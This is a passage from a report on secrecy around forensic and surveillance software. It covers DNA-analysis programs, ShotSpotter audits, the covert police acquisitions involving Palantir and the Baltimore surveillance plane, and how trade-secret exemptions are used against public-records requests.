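Publication allowed others to measure the effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with the function switched on and then off, using 439 DNA mixtures with known contributors from the laboratory's own validation study. Defence lawyers had obtained those data on paper through earlier litigation, and had to scan them and transcribe parts by hand. The function removed data from 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7 per cent.

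Far fewer conclusions changed. The verbal description of the evidence changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA. The researchers reported that the function newly implicated someone in five of 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed, and newly cleared someone in four.

Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people. Their table of verbal descriptions gives weaker support for this. Someone was wrongly implicated in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons with the function on and in 23 with it off, although the function changed which people the program implicated. The team included Adams and two lawyers from public-defence organisations, so it had an interest in the dispute, but it published enough detail for readers to check the conclusion.

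The study undermines the laboratory's reason for not reporting the change, because a function that removes data from almost a quarter of validation samples is a substantial alteration. It doesn't establish whether the function affected the verdict in any of the 1,350 cases.

New York's courts later ruled against the use of FST, mainly because trial judges had admitted it without a hearing on whether scientists accepted it. In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals noted that the program's only developer was also its only user, and called this "an invitation to bias". Cadman Williams's murder conviction still stood, because prosecutors also had an eyewitness, video footage and a former girlfriend who said he had admitted shooting someone. The court reached a similar result in *People v Easley*. Appeals judges ordered new trials in *People v Applewhite*, where the other evidence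 was weaker, and in *People v Pelt*, a gun-possession case.

Trial judges had relied on one another's rulings that the laboratory's methods were acceptable. The Court of Appeals traced about ten such rulings on a related technique, which the laboratory used on tiny DNA samples, back to a single decision that had relied on the laboratory's internal studies.

### Errors in STRmix

The makers of STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor, publish its coding faults. Their *Summary of miscodes*, updated in May 2024, lists fifteen that affected likelihood ratios. They describe most of the effects as small.

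A laboratory in Queensland, Australia, found the best-known fault in December 2014. It could occur only in mixtures of three or four people, when one contributor was already known and an unknown contributor could have had the same DNA profile. Press reports said it had affected 60 criminal cases. STRmix replied that Queensland had reissued statements in 24 of them, all before trial, and that the ratio in the murder case that the press had featured had not changed.

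STRmix (2016) gives figures for other places. South Australia's laboratory found the conditions for the error in 15 of about 17,000 calculations, and New Zealand's found that seven of about 3,700 profiles needed another look. The largest change South Australia reported was a 25-fold drop in the ratio, from about 12.6 million to about 500,000, but either number would probably sound overwhelming to a jury. Another ratio fell from 2 to 1, which meant it went from slightly supporting the prosecution to not supporting it at all.

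These figures come from the developers, who have an interest in making the errors look minor. But the disclosure shows that a company can describe its faults publicly without revealing its code, and the laboratories that use the program can check the account against their own cases.

Outside code reviewers contributed little to finding the faults. By 2021, experts had inspected STRmix's code three times under confidentiality terms. None identified a fault that affected its performance, although the developers now know that some were present. Of the fourteen faults known by then, people noticed three because a result looked odd. Users and developers found the other eleven by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers.

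Adams, who had reviewed the code, testified that he had learned important things about how STRmix worked that he could not have learned elsewhere. A trial judge in Washington State went further and said Adams had found problems that "negatively affected" the software. STRmix objected that these words appear nowhere in Adams's testimony. The judge seems to have mistaken learning how the program works for finding a fault in it.

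A single inspection may not be enough, because a corrected fault can return. STRmix could give wrong results when a count exceeded 2,147,483,647, the largest number the software could store there. The developers corrected this in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. Most affected runs failed with an error message, but a few finished and could have wrongly excluded a real contributor.

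Courts have continued to accept STRmix. In March 2025 the New Jersey Superior Court (2025) denied Paul Caneiro's request to exclude results from two versions of the program.

### Cybercheck and the missing explanation

The Canadian company Global Intelligence said its Cybercheck software could place a suspect's phone near a crime scene by searching publicly available data for traces of the phone's contact with wireless networks. It claimed the software was more than 90 per cent accurate. Defence lawyers who asked how the software worked had trouble getting an answer.

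In a murder prosecution in Akron, Ohio, the company produced two reports about the same defendant. According to a 2024 investigation by *WIRED*, the first put his device near the scene on the wrong date. The second gave the date of the shooting but otherwise matched the first. An Ohio judge excluded Cybercheck's evidence after the company's founder refused to disclose the method. NBC News reported the same year that a New York judge had also excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown it was reliable.

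The defence lawyers in Akron could challenge Cybercheck by comparing its reports, without reading any code. But a contradiction between two reports doesn't show whether it came from a typing error, bad data or a method that never worked. The judge's ruling protected one defendant but didn't resolve that question for anyone else.

### Audits of ShotSpotter

City auditors examined ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, without seeing its software. Microphones on buildings and street lights pick up loud sounds, software estimates where they came from and whether they were gunfire, and the company's staff review them before alerting the police. The auditors used their authority over city departments to obtain police records, then checked what officers had found when they responded to the alerts.

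Chicago's inspector general reported in August 2021 on 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. Officers recorded stopping someone in connection with 1,056 alerts, about 2.1 per cent. The inspector general also found that some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or searching people there.

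New York City's comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, published an audit in June 2024. In eight sampled months of 2022 and 2023, police confirmed shootings after between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts. The audit gives a full breakdown for June 2023:

| Police conclusion, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
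| **Total** | **940** | **100%** |

The company, now called SoundThinking, objects that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. Someone may fire a gun and leave before police arrive, witnesses may stay silent, and a revolver doesn't eject cartridge cases. The objection is valid and applies to most of New York's alerts, so it would be wrong to say that ShotSpotter mistook other noises for gunfire 87 per cent of the time.

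The company has claimed 97 per cent accuracy, based on a study it commissioned that relied on police customers to report errors. If officers find nothing and nobody reports a mistake, the alert counts as correct. The auditors' figures treat these uncertain alerts the opposite way, and neither source is enough to determine how many were gunfire.

To find out, an independent tester would have to fire guns and make similar noises at known times and places, or check a random sample of alerts against other recordings. But a city deciding whether to pay for the system also needs to know what police gain from responding, and the audits show that fairly well. In New York, officers confirmed a shooting about once in every eight alerts that June. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024 after a long political dispute in which the inspector general's figures were one argument among several.

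### What code review, testing and audits can detect

An examiner reading code can find instructions that ordinary tests rarely trigger, such as the Alcotest's memory error. A test using a laboratory solution of known strength would seldom need a third sample, because the readings should be similar each time. Examiners can also find undisclosed rules, such as FST's removal of data. But experts can overlook a rule in a large program, as they did with the Alcotest's fuel-cell adjustment, and when they do find one, the code may not show how often it matters.

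Testing measures how often a flaw changes the results. It works best when the examiner knows the right answers and can try unusual conditions as well as the vendor's chosen samples. FST's examiners learned the most by combining testing with code review. They read the code to find which function to switch off, then ran the program on the validation samples to see how many results changed. From the code alone, they could only have said that the function might matter.

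Neither method settles disagreements about assumptions. The analyses in *Chubbs* at least pointed the same way, but *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* describes a case in which STRmix and TrueAllele reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not being a contributor, while TrueAllele gave 1.2 million to 16.7 million in favour of his being one. The study traced the disagreement to differences in the programs' models, thresholds and estimates of how much DNA each person had left.

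An outcome audit examines what happened when people used the system on real cases. It can uncover skipped procedures, wasted police time or a harmful setting, even if the vendor refuses all access to the software. But the auditor often doesn't know whether the system was right in a given case, which is why unconfirmed ShotSpotter alerts are hard to interpret.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Faults it finds well | Faults it can miss |
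|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The code for the version in use | Rare errors and undisclosed rules | Bad calibration, misuse, and how often an error matters |
| Testing | A working copy and samples with known answers | Wrong results and changes between versions | Conditions that the samples do not include |
| Separate recalculation | The method, input data and intermediate results | Arithmetic errors, as in STRmix | Flawed assumptions that both calculations share |
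| Outcome audit | Records of use and what happened afterwards | Broken rules, poor practical results, harmful settings | The technical cause, and errors that nobody recorded |

The easiest useful step is often to ask for the version number and a list of changes. The laboratory altered FST after the state commission had approved it, and a new version of the Alcotest software introduced New Jersey's wider range. An auditor who knows about a change can decide whether it calls for a new test, a look at the code or a comparison of results from before and after.

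### How often does secrecy hide a fault?

The systems that outsiders have examined may be worse than the rest, because nobody chose them at random. A defendant usually asks to examine a system when its result looks doubtful, and a judge is more likely to agree when an expert can point to a specific concern. Journalists then report the faults. These cases therefore can't show how common faults are across all systems.

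Suppose agencies use 100 secret systems, and outsiders examine ten and find serious faults in six. The total number of faulty systems could be anywhere from six, if the other 90 are all sound, to 96, if they are all faulty. The ten examinations do not narrow that range, or justify an estimate of 60, without some reason to think that those ten resemble the others.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, making the examined systems better than average. A vendor that knows its product is weak has the strongest reason to refuse access, and a prosecutor can give up the evidence or offer a plea before anyone examines the product. In Ohio, the judge's exclusion of Cybercheck ended the inquiry into how it worked. A company confident in its product may be more willing to accept a review.

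Confidential access also leaves gaps in the public record of what examiners found. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* mentions that TrueAllele's maker has let defence experts review its code. Protective orders can prevent these experts from publishing their findings, and those who find nothing wrong have little reason to publish. STRmix's three inspections are publicly known largely because the company cited them in its own defence.

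The record is enough to reject a vendor's claim that secrecy is harmless because its product has passed internal tests. FST and the Alcotest had both passed such tests, and outside examiners still found faults in them. To estimate how common such faults are, someone would have to examine systems chosen at random, including ones that no defendant has complained about, and publish every result.

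## How is surveillance technology acquired without legislators knowing?

Picking systems at random for examination requires a list of the ones in use. Police obtain much of their surveillance technology in ways that bypass the budget, competitive bidding or a legislative vote, so legislators may be unable to get such a list even though they control public money and can ask how it is spent.

### How a purchase normally reaches a vote

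A police department that wants new cameras normally asks for the money in its annual budget. The city then publishes a description of what it needs, and companies submit bids. The council, or a board that approves contracts, votes on the agreement with the winner. Legislators learn the cost and purpose from the budget, and what the equipment has to do from the published description. They should also be able to learn from the contract who will hold the data and for how long.

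Cities commonly let officials make small purchases without a council vote. Some councils have little say even over large ones. The New Orleans council does not approve police contracts or policies, so its best chance of noticing a new system is in the budget.

### The ways around it

A federal grant removes the local cost, at least at first. In a 2026 account of "free" surveillance technology, EFF explains that the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice reimburse cities for plate readers, video analysis and similar tools. Vendors such as Flock and Lexipol, which writes policies for police, offer to find suitable grants and tailor the applications. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock system. The city then owed about $39,000 a year, so it would pay about $156,000 over five years.

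Police in much of the United States can also keep some of the cash and property they seize in connection with crime. A department that can legally spend the proceeds directly can buy equipment without requesting money from the city budget.

Police foundations are private charities that raise money for a police force. A foundation can buy a product and give it to the police, as the Los Angeles Police Foundation did with software from the data-analysis company Palantir. The foundation may then argue that public-records law does not apply to it. Atlanta's police foundation tried this, but a Georgia court held that the law covered some of its purchases for police. Other gifts are public, such as the $9.4 million that the billionaire Chris Larsen gave for a surveillance centre in San Francisco. Legislators still have little reason to weigh such a gift against other needs, because they could not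 spend the money on anything else.

Free trials often do not need the approval that a purchase would. Denver's police arranged two trials of drones that fly to emergency calls: one with Flock, due to run through August 2026, and one with Skydio, a drone maker that works with Axon. EFF points out that a drone can also carry other technologies, such as a license plate reader. Vendors can also offer free service when a contract ends. When police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, the company let them keep using it for free.

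Buying under another agency's contract saves time. One agency holds a tender, and others order from the winning company on the same terms, as the city in the face-matching example did. A council may still vote on the cost, but nobody in its city has written a specification or compared rival products.

Police can also use a system that belongs to someone else. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes New Orleans rules that required several staff members at a separate centre to agree on a face match before police received it. The police may have got around those rules by working with Project NOLA, a private organisation with its own face-recognition cameras.

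The last route begins with a purchase that the council did approve. Vendors now run their products remotely as subscriptions, so they can add functions later, perhaps with only a software update. Stanley and Yu report that plate readers are starting to collect video, and that Flock plans to connect its system to data brokers who sell information about people. Axon and Flock each sell plate readers, cameras, drones and emergency-call services, and both want to become the "operating system" of a police department. Much of the June 2026 study concerns what such companies could do rather than what they have done. But if a vendor does add a function, a council that voted for plate readers gets no second vote unless the contract or a local law requires one.

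### New Orleans: Palantir's gift

James Carville, a Democratic political strategist and paid adviser to Palantir, has said that the company's work in New Orleans was entirely his idea. He and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met Mayor Mitch Landrieu, who signed an agreement on 23 February 2012 giving the city free use of software that can cost police millions of dollars a year in licences and support. The agreement never went through public procurement because the city treated the software as a charitable contribution to the mayor's violence-reduction programme. Ali Winston reported this in a 2018 investigation for The Verge and Type Investigations.

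An analyst would enter a nickname, phone number or partial licence plate, and the software would search police files, jail phone calls and social media for links to people who had shot someone or been shot. It also searched cards that officers filled in after stopping people, even when they made no arrest. The police used these links to list about 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. They called some of those in custody or under court supervision to meetings where attendees were offered job training and threatened with severe prosecution for new crimes.

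In return, New Orleans gave Palantir free access to criminal and other records for training its forecasting software. In late 2013 the company approached Chicago's police about a package based on the New Orleans work. It eventually priced the package at $3 million, but Chicago did not buy it.

Within the city government, only the mayor's office, the city attorney and the police appear to have known about the arrangement. The council's president, Jason Williams, had never heard of it, and neither had Susan Guidry, who chaired the council's criminal justice committee, or defence lawyers. In one gang member's trial, the government handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence without mentioning Palantir, according to a source familiar with the case.

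Carville praised the arrangement on a California radio station in 2014, and Palantir mentioned it in a 2015 report on its charitable work. But the public descriptions that Winston found left out the forecasts about individuals and the collection of social media posts. A council member who came across them would have learned that the company was helping the city reduce violence, but not how it was doing so.

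Two weeks after the investigation appeared, Landrieu's office announced it would not renew the agreement. Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018) also describes a challenge by Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering and drug conspiracy. His lawyer argued that prosecutors might have withheld Palantir evidence that could have helped him. The district attorney's spokesman replied that the software had played no part in the case. A judge later allowed subpoenas for the city's Palantir records.

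By October 2018 the next mayor's staff were quietly developing another tool to identify high-risk residents, according to The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract, Cantrell administration works on new* (2018). They intended it for social services rather than arrests. One of the two main analysts who had used Palantir's software took a leading role. The project's academic adviser suggested meeting with residents to avoid repeating the Palantir experience, but a volunteer on the panel thought this sounded "VERY time intensive and painful". The city council banned predictive policing in December 2020 (NACDL, *Garbage In, Gospel Out*), nearly three years after its members learned that the city's police had been doing it.

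### Baltimore: a donor's plane

In 2016 the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold paid for a plane to photograph Baltimore. They gave the money anonymously through a fund that the police controlled at the Baltimore Community Foundation, whose president claimed to know nothing about the project. Funding it this way kept the programme out of the normal budget process (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2020).

An Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, owned and operated the plane. Analysts could follow people and cars to and from a crime scene by moving back and forth through the plane's photographs. *Baltimore Police took 1 million surveillance photos of city* (Linderman, 2016) reported that the company flew about 100 times between January and August and took more than a million pictures. The police did not initially tell the mayor, the council or other elected officials.

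Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the flights in late August. Baltimore's public defenders, who had not known about them, asked the police to preserve the images in case they could help clients prove their innocence. Commissioner Kevin Davis replied on 20 September that the company had saved all of them. The police had told the public that the company kept images for only 45 days unless an investigation needed them. The ACLU's *Baltimore Aerial Surveillance Program Retained Data Despite 45-Day Privacy Policy Limit* puts the time since the first flight at 251 days.

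The police planned more flights that October, but the programme ended after a public outcry. They brought it back in 2020, this time after the commissioner had publicly announced the plan in December 2019. The city's Board of Estimates approved the contract on 1 April 2020, with $3.69 million from the Arnolds' organisation. The police also agreed to outside evaluations, although the Pulitzer Center noted that the same donor was paying some of the evaluators.

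*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, describes how long the company kept its images. The commissioner had told the board that the company would delete unanalysed images after 45 days, but the contract did not require it to delete anything. Auditors from New York University's Policing Project found that the company kept every image indefinitely for the first three months. After that, it still kept a whole day's images whenever police asked about a crime that day and the cameras had captured something relevant, which happened on most days.

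Because the public had been told in advance, auditors were able to discover that the police had broken their promise. A new mayor who opposed the programme took office that December, and the board ended the contract in February 2021. Four months later the Fourth Circuit ruled, by eight votes to seven, that police could not search the data without a warrant.

### Delaware: a ban on telling elected officials

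The Delaware State Police first acquired a cell-site simulator from Harris in 2010, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Delaware State Police*. That year a detective signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, worded much like Tucson's. In an attached letter, a Harris account manager wrote that police could not discuss the equipment with "elected officials". Techdirt's *Harris Stingray Nondisclosure Agreement Forbids Cops From Telling Legislators About Surveillance Tech* quotes both documents. Harris cited a federal law that restricts the sale and advertising of interception devices, but Techdirt points out that the law does not stop police from talking to other parts of government.

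In 2015 Jonathan Rudenberg, a security researcher, asked the police for their purchase records and any nondisclosure agreements. The police refused to release anything, citing their nondisclosure agreement with the FBI. Their lawyers then told the Delaware Department of Justice that it was the only one they had signed for the equipment. The department's *FOIA Opinion Letter to Mr. Jonathan Rudenberg* (2015) concluded that the agreement was a public record despite its confidentiality terms. The department also understood that the police had no warrant applications for the equipment.

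Rudenberg appealed with help from the ACLU. A week before the scheduled hearing, the US Department of Justice submitted a statement in which an FBI agent repeated the Bureau's warning about suspects evading the equipment. In *Rudenberg v. The Chief Deputy Attorney General* (2016), the Delaware Superior Court declined to consider the new facts in the statement. The police had called the Harris agreement "mythical" in court, according to Techdirt, but they found it after the court told them to search again.

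By June 2017 they had handed over the agreement and some of the warrant applications that they had claimed not to have. ACLU of Delaware's *Rudenberg v. Delaware DOJ* (2017) praised the applications, in which officers explained the technology clearly and promised to delete bystanders' data. If these examples are typical, Delaware's judges knew far more about the device than legislators did. The police had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the equipment without competitive bidding.

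The ACLU settled the case once it had the documents. Greg Lavelle, a minority-party leader in the state senate, said that the clause did not offend him and that lawmakers were among the worst at keeping secrets. Other legislators would not answer questions about it. The lawsuit gave legislators a chance to question the police but could not require them to do so.

### Did the police need to move that fast?

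Some shortcuts are reasonable, because a council cannot vote on every software licence and police cannot delay a manhunt until the next council meeting. Cities can also use trials to avoid buying something useless. New Orleans tried ShotSpotter in part of the city from June 2025 until the end of February 2026. Public reports credited the system with one arrest, and in March the police told the council they would not recommend a long-term contract, according to Hoodline's *ShotSpotter Flops in New Orleans* (2026).

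The three secret programmes are harder to defend on these grounds. Delaware's equipment was not a small purchase. New Orleans got Palantir's software for free, but that shows price is a poor guide to which systems legislators should vote on. Some cities now require a vote on surveillance technology regardless of its price.

New Orleans and Baltimore both had serious problems with violence. Davis argued that the plane would let police pursue particular suspects instead of stopping everyone in a neighbourhood. An emergency might have justified the first flight, or the first few weeks of Palantir's software, without consulting the council. But Baltimore's flights were spread over eight months, and the New Orleans mayor's office extended Palantir's agreement three times over six years. In 2020, Baltimore's police went from a public announcement to a signed contract in about four months.

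The case for a trial is strongest in Baltimore. The National Policing Institute's *A review of the Baltimore Police Department’s use of persistent surveillance* (2017) concluded that the surveillance plane might help solve more crimes at lower cost, and called for a more rigorous evaluation before American police used such systems more widely. But secrecy makes a trial harder to evaluate. Two criminologists studied the New Orleans violence-reduction programme without knowing that it used forecasting software. They found no significant fall in killings in the targeted neighbourhoods when the programme began, but they could not have measured what the software contributed.

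### What a legislature loses by learning late

News coverage ended Palantir's work in New Orleans within weeks, and public anger stopped Baltimore's first flights. So legislators who find out late can still help close a programme down, especially if voters are angry too, but they have much less control over what it leaves behind.

A council's usual threat is to withhold money, which has little force when a donor is paying, when the police have already spent the grant, or when the vendor is willing to work for free. Equipment may stay on even after a council votes against the contract. In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension for Flock's cameras, but the mayor's office let them keep running while a task force reviewed them.

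By then police may also have come to rely on the system. A presentation co-written by one of the New Orleans analysts called Palantir's software an "integral part of the investigative process", and the city's gang unit used it to help arrest 83 people between 2012 and 2014. Ending the agreement in 2018 did not reopen those cases. In Baltimore, police and the company deleted most of the images from the 2020 flights but kept 14.2 per cent because they related to about 200 criminal cases. About 150 of these were still under investigation, and both defendants and prosecutors might need the evidence.

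Those images stayed with the company. After the 2016 flights, it considered marketing its surveillance data to insurers, according to the ACLU. Stanley and Yu add that a vendor with remote control can disable a customer's cameras in a dispute, and that a police department would have trouble detecting whether the vendor had copied its data. They recommend that vendors store police data in encrypted form, with keys that only the department holds. A council can insist on this before anyone signs the contract, but if it learns about the system years later, it has to negotiate with a company that already has the data.

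## How far do trade-secret exemptions defeat public-records requests?

People who did not hear about a purchase in advance can request the records afterwards. Agencies and vendors often object that the records contain trade secrets or confidential business information. That objection has been easier to defend under federal law since 2019. State laws vary, and in California several vendors have gone to court to stop an agency from releasing records.

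### How the Supreme Court changed Exemption 4

Most disputes over FOIA's Exemption 4 are about what "confidential" means, because the Act does not define it. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington decided that information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company that supplied it. Other appeals courts adopted versions of this test. The Washington court later declined to apply it to information that companies supplied voluntarily, and asked only whether the company would customarily keep it from the public.

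The test reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over food-stamp data. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop had received from the programme each year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the shops' names and addresses but not the amounts. At trial, its witnesses testified that rivals could use the figures to choose sites for new shops or estimate a competitor's total sales. The judge accepted that releasing the amounts might cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them.

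The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, joined the case and did. It lost in 2018 because the appeals judges considered the feared harm speculative, as annual totals revealed little about a shop's profits, stock or market share (Justia, *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute*, 2018).

The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch looked up "confidential" in dictionaries from the 1960s, when Congress wrote the exemption, and found that it meant private or secret. None of the definitions mentioned competitive harm. He concluded that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always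 necessary.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two other justices, agreed that the old test was too strict but wanted companies to show some genuine economic harm. Without that requirement, he feared, agencies would withhold information "for reasons no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

The new test requires a company to actually keep the information private, so a requester can defeat the claim by finding the same information in a brochure or on another agency's website. Spivack understates this requirement in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* by saying that companies can meet the test simply by labelling information confidential.

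### The harm requirement that Congress added

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 separately limits secrecy. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The *Argus Leader* had made its request before the Act took effect, and the Supreme Court did not mention the new requirement.

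Lower courts then disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) contrasts two rulings from 2019. In a case about defence contractors, a federal judge in California decided that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Every disclosure ends confidentiality, so on this reading the harm requirement adds nothing. In a case about border wall contracts, a judge in Washington required genuine harm to the supplier's economic or business interests.

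The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, adopted the second reading in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Its judges reasoned that Congress must have meant the new requirement to have some effect. As of early 2024, it was the only appeals court to have decided the question. An agency in that circuit must now show that disclosure would hurt the company commercially or financially, though the harm need not be substantial.

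Charles Seife, the journalism professor who brought the case, still lost. He wanted parts of a drug company's clinical-study reports, but the Food and Drug Administration had explained in reasonable detail how releasing them would hurt the company. The judges added that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that might benefit public health.

More recent cases suggest that the harm requirement helps requesters only some of the time. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) summarises an August ruling that let the government withhold parts of the documents Tyson Foods submitted to get approval for a climate-friendly beef label. The judge found that disclosure would foreseeably cause competitive harm. The Farm Labor Organizing Committee (2026) was still arguing in January that the Department of Labor had no good reason to withhold the names of tobacco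 buyers, five years after its first briefs on the question. The same rules apply to a FOIA suit over the Pentagon's AI contracts.

Information must also be "commercial" to fall under this part of the exemption. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered whether the Bureau of Prisons could conceal who supplied pentobarbital for executions. The Bureau argued that bad publicity could cost the suppliers business. The court ruled that the information itself must be commercial, and that the possibility of public anger doesn't make it commercial. A surveillance vendor would therefore need a better reason for withholding its name than the fear that people will object to its product.

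### Three tests for one price

Suppose a reporter asks a federal agency what it paid to license face-matching software. The vendor tells its prices only to customers, and the agency promised to keep them secret. The price is plainly commercial information, so the dispute is about whether it is confidential and whether releasing it would cause harm.

| Test | One total for the contract | A price for each feature | A price already online |
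|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial competitive harm (before 2019) | Probably released, because rivals learn little from it | Withheld if rivals could use it to take substantial business | Released |
| Customarily and actually private (2019) | Withheld | Withheld | Released |
| The 2019 test plus commercial harm (*Seife*) | Released unless the agency can explain how it would hurt the vendor | Probably withheld | Released |

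The 2019 decision made nondisclosure agreements like Tucson's more useful to vendors. Such an agreement did little to prove substantial harm under the old test, but it can help meet both conditions of the new one. In a court that does not require separate proof of commercial harm, a vendor and an agency can do much to exempt their contract from disclosure by agreeing to keep it secret.

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so these tests do not bind a county sheriff. California's records law exempts trade secrets, but information does not qualify as a trade secret just because it is kept private. In principle, a vendor there has to prove more than it would under Exemption 4.

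### When the vendor sues first

Normally the requester sues the agency. In a reverse suit, the company that supplied the information sues the agency to prevent disclosure. *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader* (Castellano, 2022) explains that companies can bring such suits over federal records too.

EFF calls the reverse suit a rare tool that Californians traditionally used to protect the constitutional right to privacy. Businesses have used it repeatedly in recent years, with mixed results. The self-driving car company Waymo persuaded a Sacramento judge to block the release of its trade secrets in February 2022. The state's motor-vehicle department had told Waymo that the department would otherwise have to release the documents unredacted, according to O'Hagan's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*.

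The drug company Amgen had less success keeping a price notice secret. A California law required it to warn certain purchasers before raising prices, so it emailed the notice to about 170 of them, including the state's prison health service. When Reuters asked the prison service for the notice, Amgen sued and won a temporary order against disclosure, according to Midpage. BBK's *New Public Records Act Opinion Considers Extent of Trade Secret Privilege* reports that in 2020 an appeals court held that giving a secret to outsiders may end its protection, even when the law requires the disclosure. A surveillance vendor that quotes the same prices to dozens of police forces could face a similar argument, though it could answer that the police had promised secrecy and Amgen's purchasers had not.

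In a reverse suit, the agency may have little reason to defend disclosure. New Flyer, a bus manufacturer, had a contract of about $500 million with Los Angeles's transit authority and had promised to create jobs at stated wages. Jobs to Move America, a labour group, asked for records showing whether the company had kept its promise. The authority planned to release them but did not resist when New Flyer sued to block the release, so the group spent more than 18 months in court. According to the First Amendment Coalition, the judge found that the records had nothing to do with trade secrets and that the public interest would outweigh any harm even if they did.

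The group then discovered that New Flyer had paid many workers no more than $17 an hour early in the contract, although it had promised wages of up to nearly $50. The group filed a fraud complaint, which New Flyer settled for $7 million without admitting wrongdoing. Critics needed this wage information to check whether the company was keeping its promises, but New Flyer had described it as a trade secret.

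Sometimes nobody opposes the company in court. *Tentative Ruling* (Chalfant, 2025) concerns a suit by the transit company Cubic against Los Angeles County and its transit authority. Cubic had served its papers on both public bodies, but the court's file did not show that it had served the other two parties. As of a week before the ruling, nobody had filed an opposition. In such a case, the judge hears only the company's account of how valuable the secret is.

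### Pen-Link and the San Joaquin sheriff

Pen-Link, a Nebraska company, sells software to police for investigating electronic communications, and its subsidiary Cobwebs Technologies sells tools for monitoring people online. In 2024 EFF asked the sheriff's office in San Joaquin County, California, for records of its dealings with them. The office sent 40 pages but, at Pen-Link's request, blacked out the prices and descriptions of the products.

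According to Pen-Link's *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief; Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2024), the sheriff's office decided that the trade-secret privilege belonged to Pen-Link and told the company that it would have to sue to prevent disclosure. Pen-Link sued in November, asking the court to protect two purchase orders and a price quotation, including the options that the sheriff had turned down. It also asked to withhold an employee's personal phone number, which had a much more obvious justification.

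Pen-Link named three competitors and argued that they could work out its whole price list from the price of each service and undercut it. That is plausible, but the sheriff had bought the services without competitive bidding, so the secrecy was not protecting fair competition for this contract. Pen-Link also listed as a harm that it might have to lower its prices, but this would have benefited the counties paying them. It acknowledged that it set its prices partly by studying public information about its competitors' prices.

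Pen-Link also argued that police valued its confidentiality because it let them "keep their data analysis capabilities private", and that some might avoid certain services if their purchases became public. This would be a reason for secrecy even if Pen-Link had no competitors. The argument is about police methods, which other exemptions cover, and the police are in a better position to make it.

To prove that it guarded its information, Pen-Link quoted the terms that its customers accept. Without written consent from Cobwebs, customers may not tell any third party that they use the product, what it is called, or that the agreement exists, and they may not mention Cobwebs or use the product's output in any court case or other government proceeding. As written, these terms are stricter than the FBI's agreements on cell-site simulators, which let police present the results in court. Pen-Link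 did not claim in its complaint that it had ever enforced the terms, but a defendant whose local police obeyed them would have had no way to learn about the software.

Pen-Link did not mention the California statute that voids clauses treating a purchase contract as confidential. The statute would have weakened any argument based on such a clause, but it might not have settled the matter, since the trade-secret exemption could still apply.

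EFF joined the lawsuit, and Pen-Link agreed in 2025 to disclose the prices and descriptions. In late 2023 the sheriff had paid $180,000 for a two-year subscription to Tangles, a Cobwebs product for monitoring online activity. The subscription allowed hundreds of searches a month. Its listed sources included the dark web and Webloc, which other documents describe as a tool that gives access to vast amounts of location data for any chosen area. The sheriff had declined several extras, including AI image processing. The 2022 purchase was more conventional software for analysing wiretaps and phone records that police collect with a court's approval.

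The product names probably matter more than the price. A resident who knows that the subscription includes Webloc can ask whether deputies track phones without a warrant, and a defence lawyer can ask whether they tracked a particular client.

According to EFF, Pen-Link's products and prices were already available online in trademark applications, government websites and earlier records releases. If so, the company would have had trouble proving a trade secret in California, and would probably have failed the federal test too. But the parties settled before a judge ruled on the question, so other vendors can make the same claim and requesters will have to rebut it each time.

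EFF used its own lawyers and recovered some of their fees. It estimates that hiring outside lawyers would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, a large part of what the sheriff paid for the subscription. Few residents or local newspapers would spend that to see a price. A company with a weak trade-secret claim can therefore keep a record secret if the requester gives up before a judge considers the claim.

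Spivack reports that AI companies, while asking state and local governments for permission to build data centres, are now also pressing them to invoke trade-secret exemptions at nearly every opportunity.

### How often are trade secrets the obstacle?

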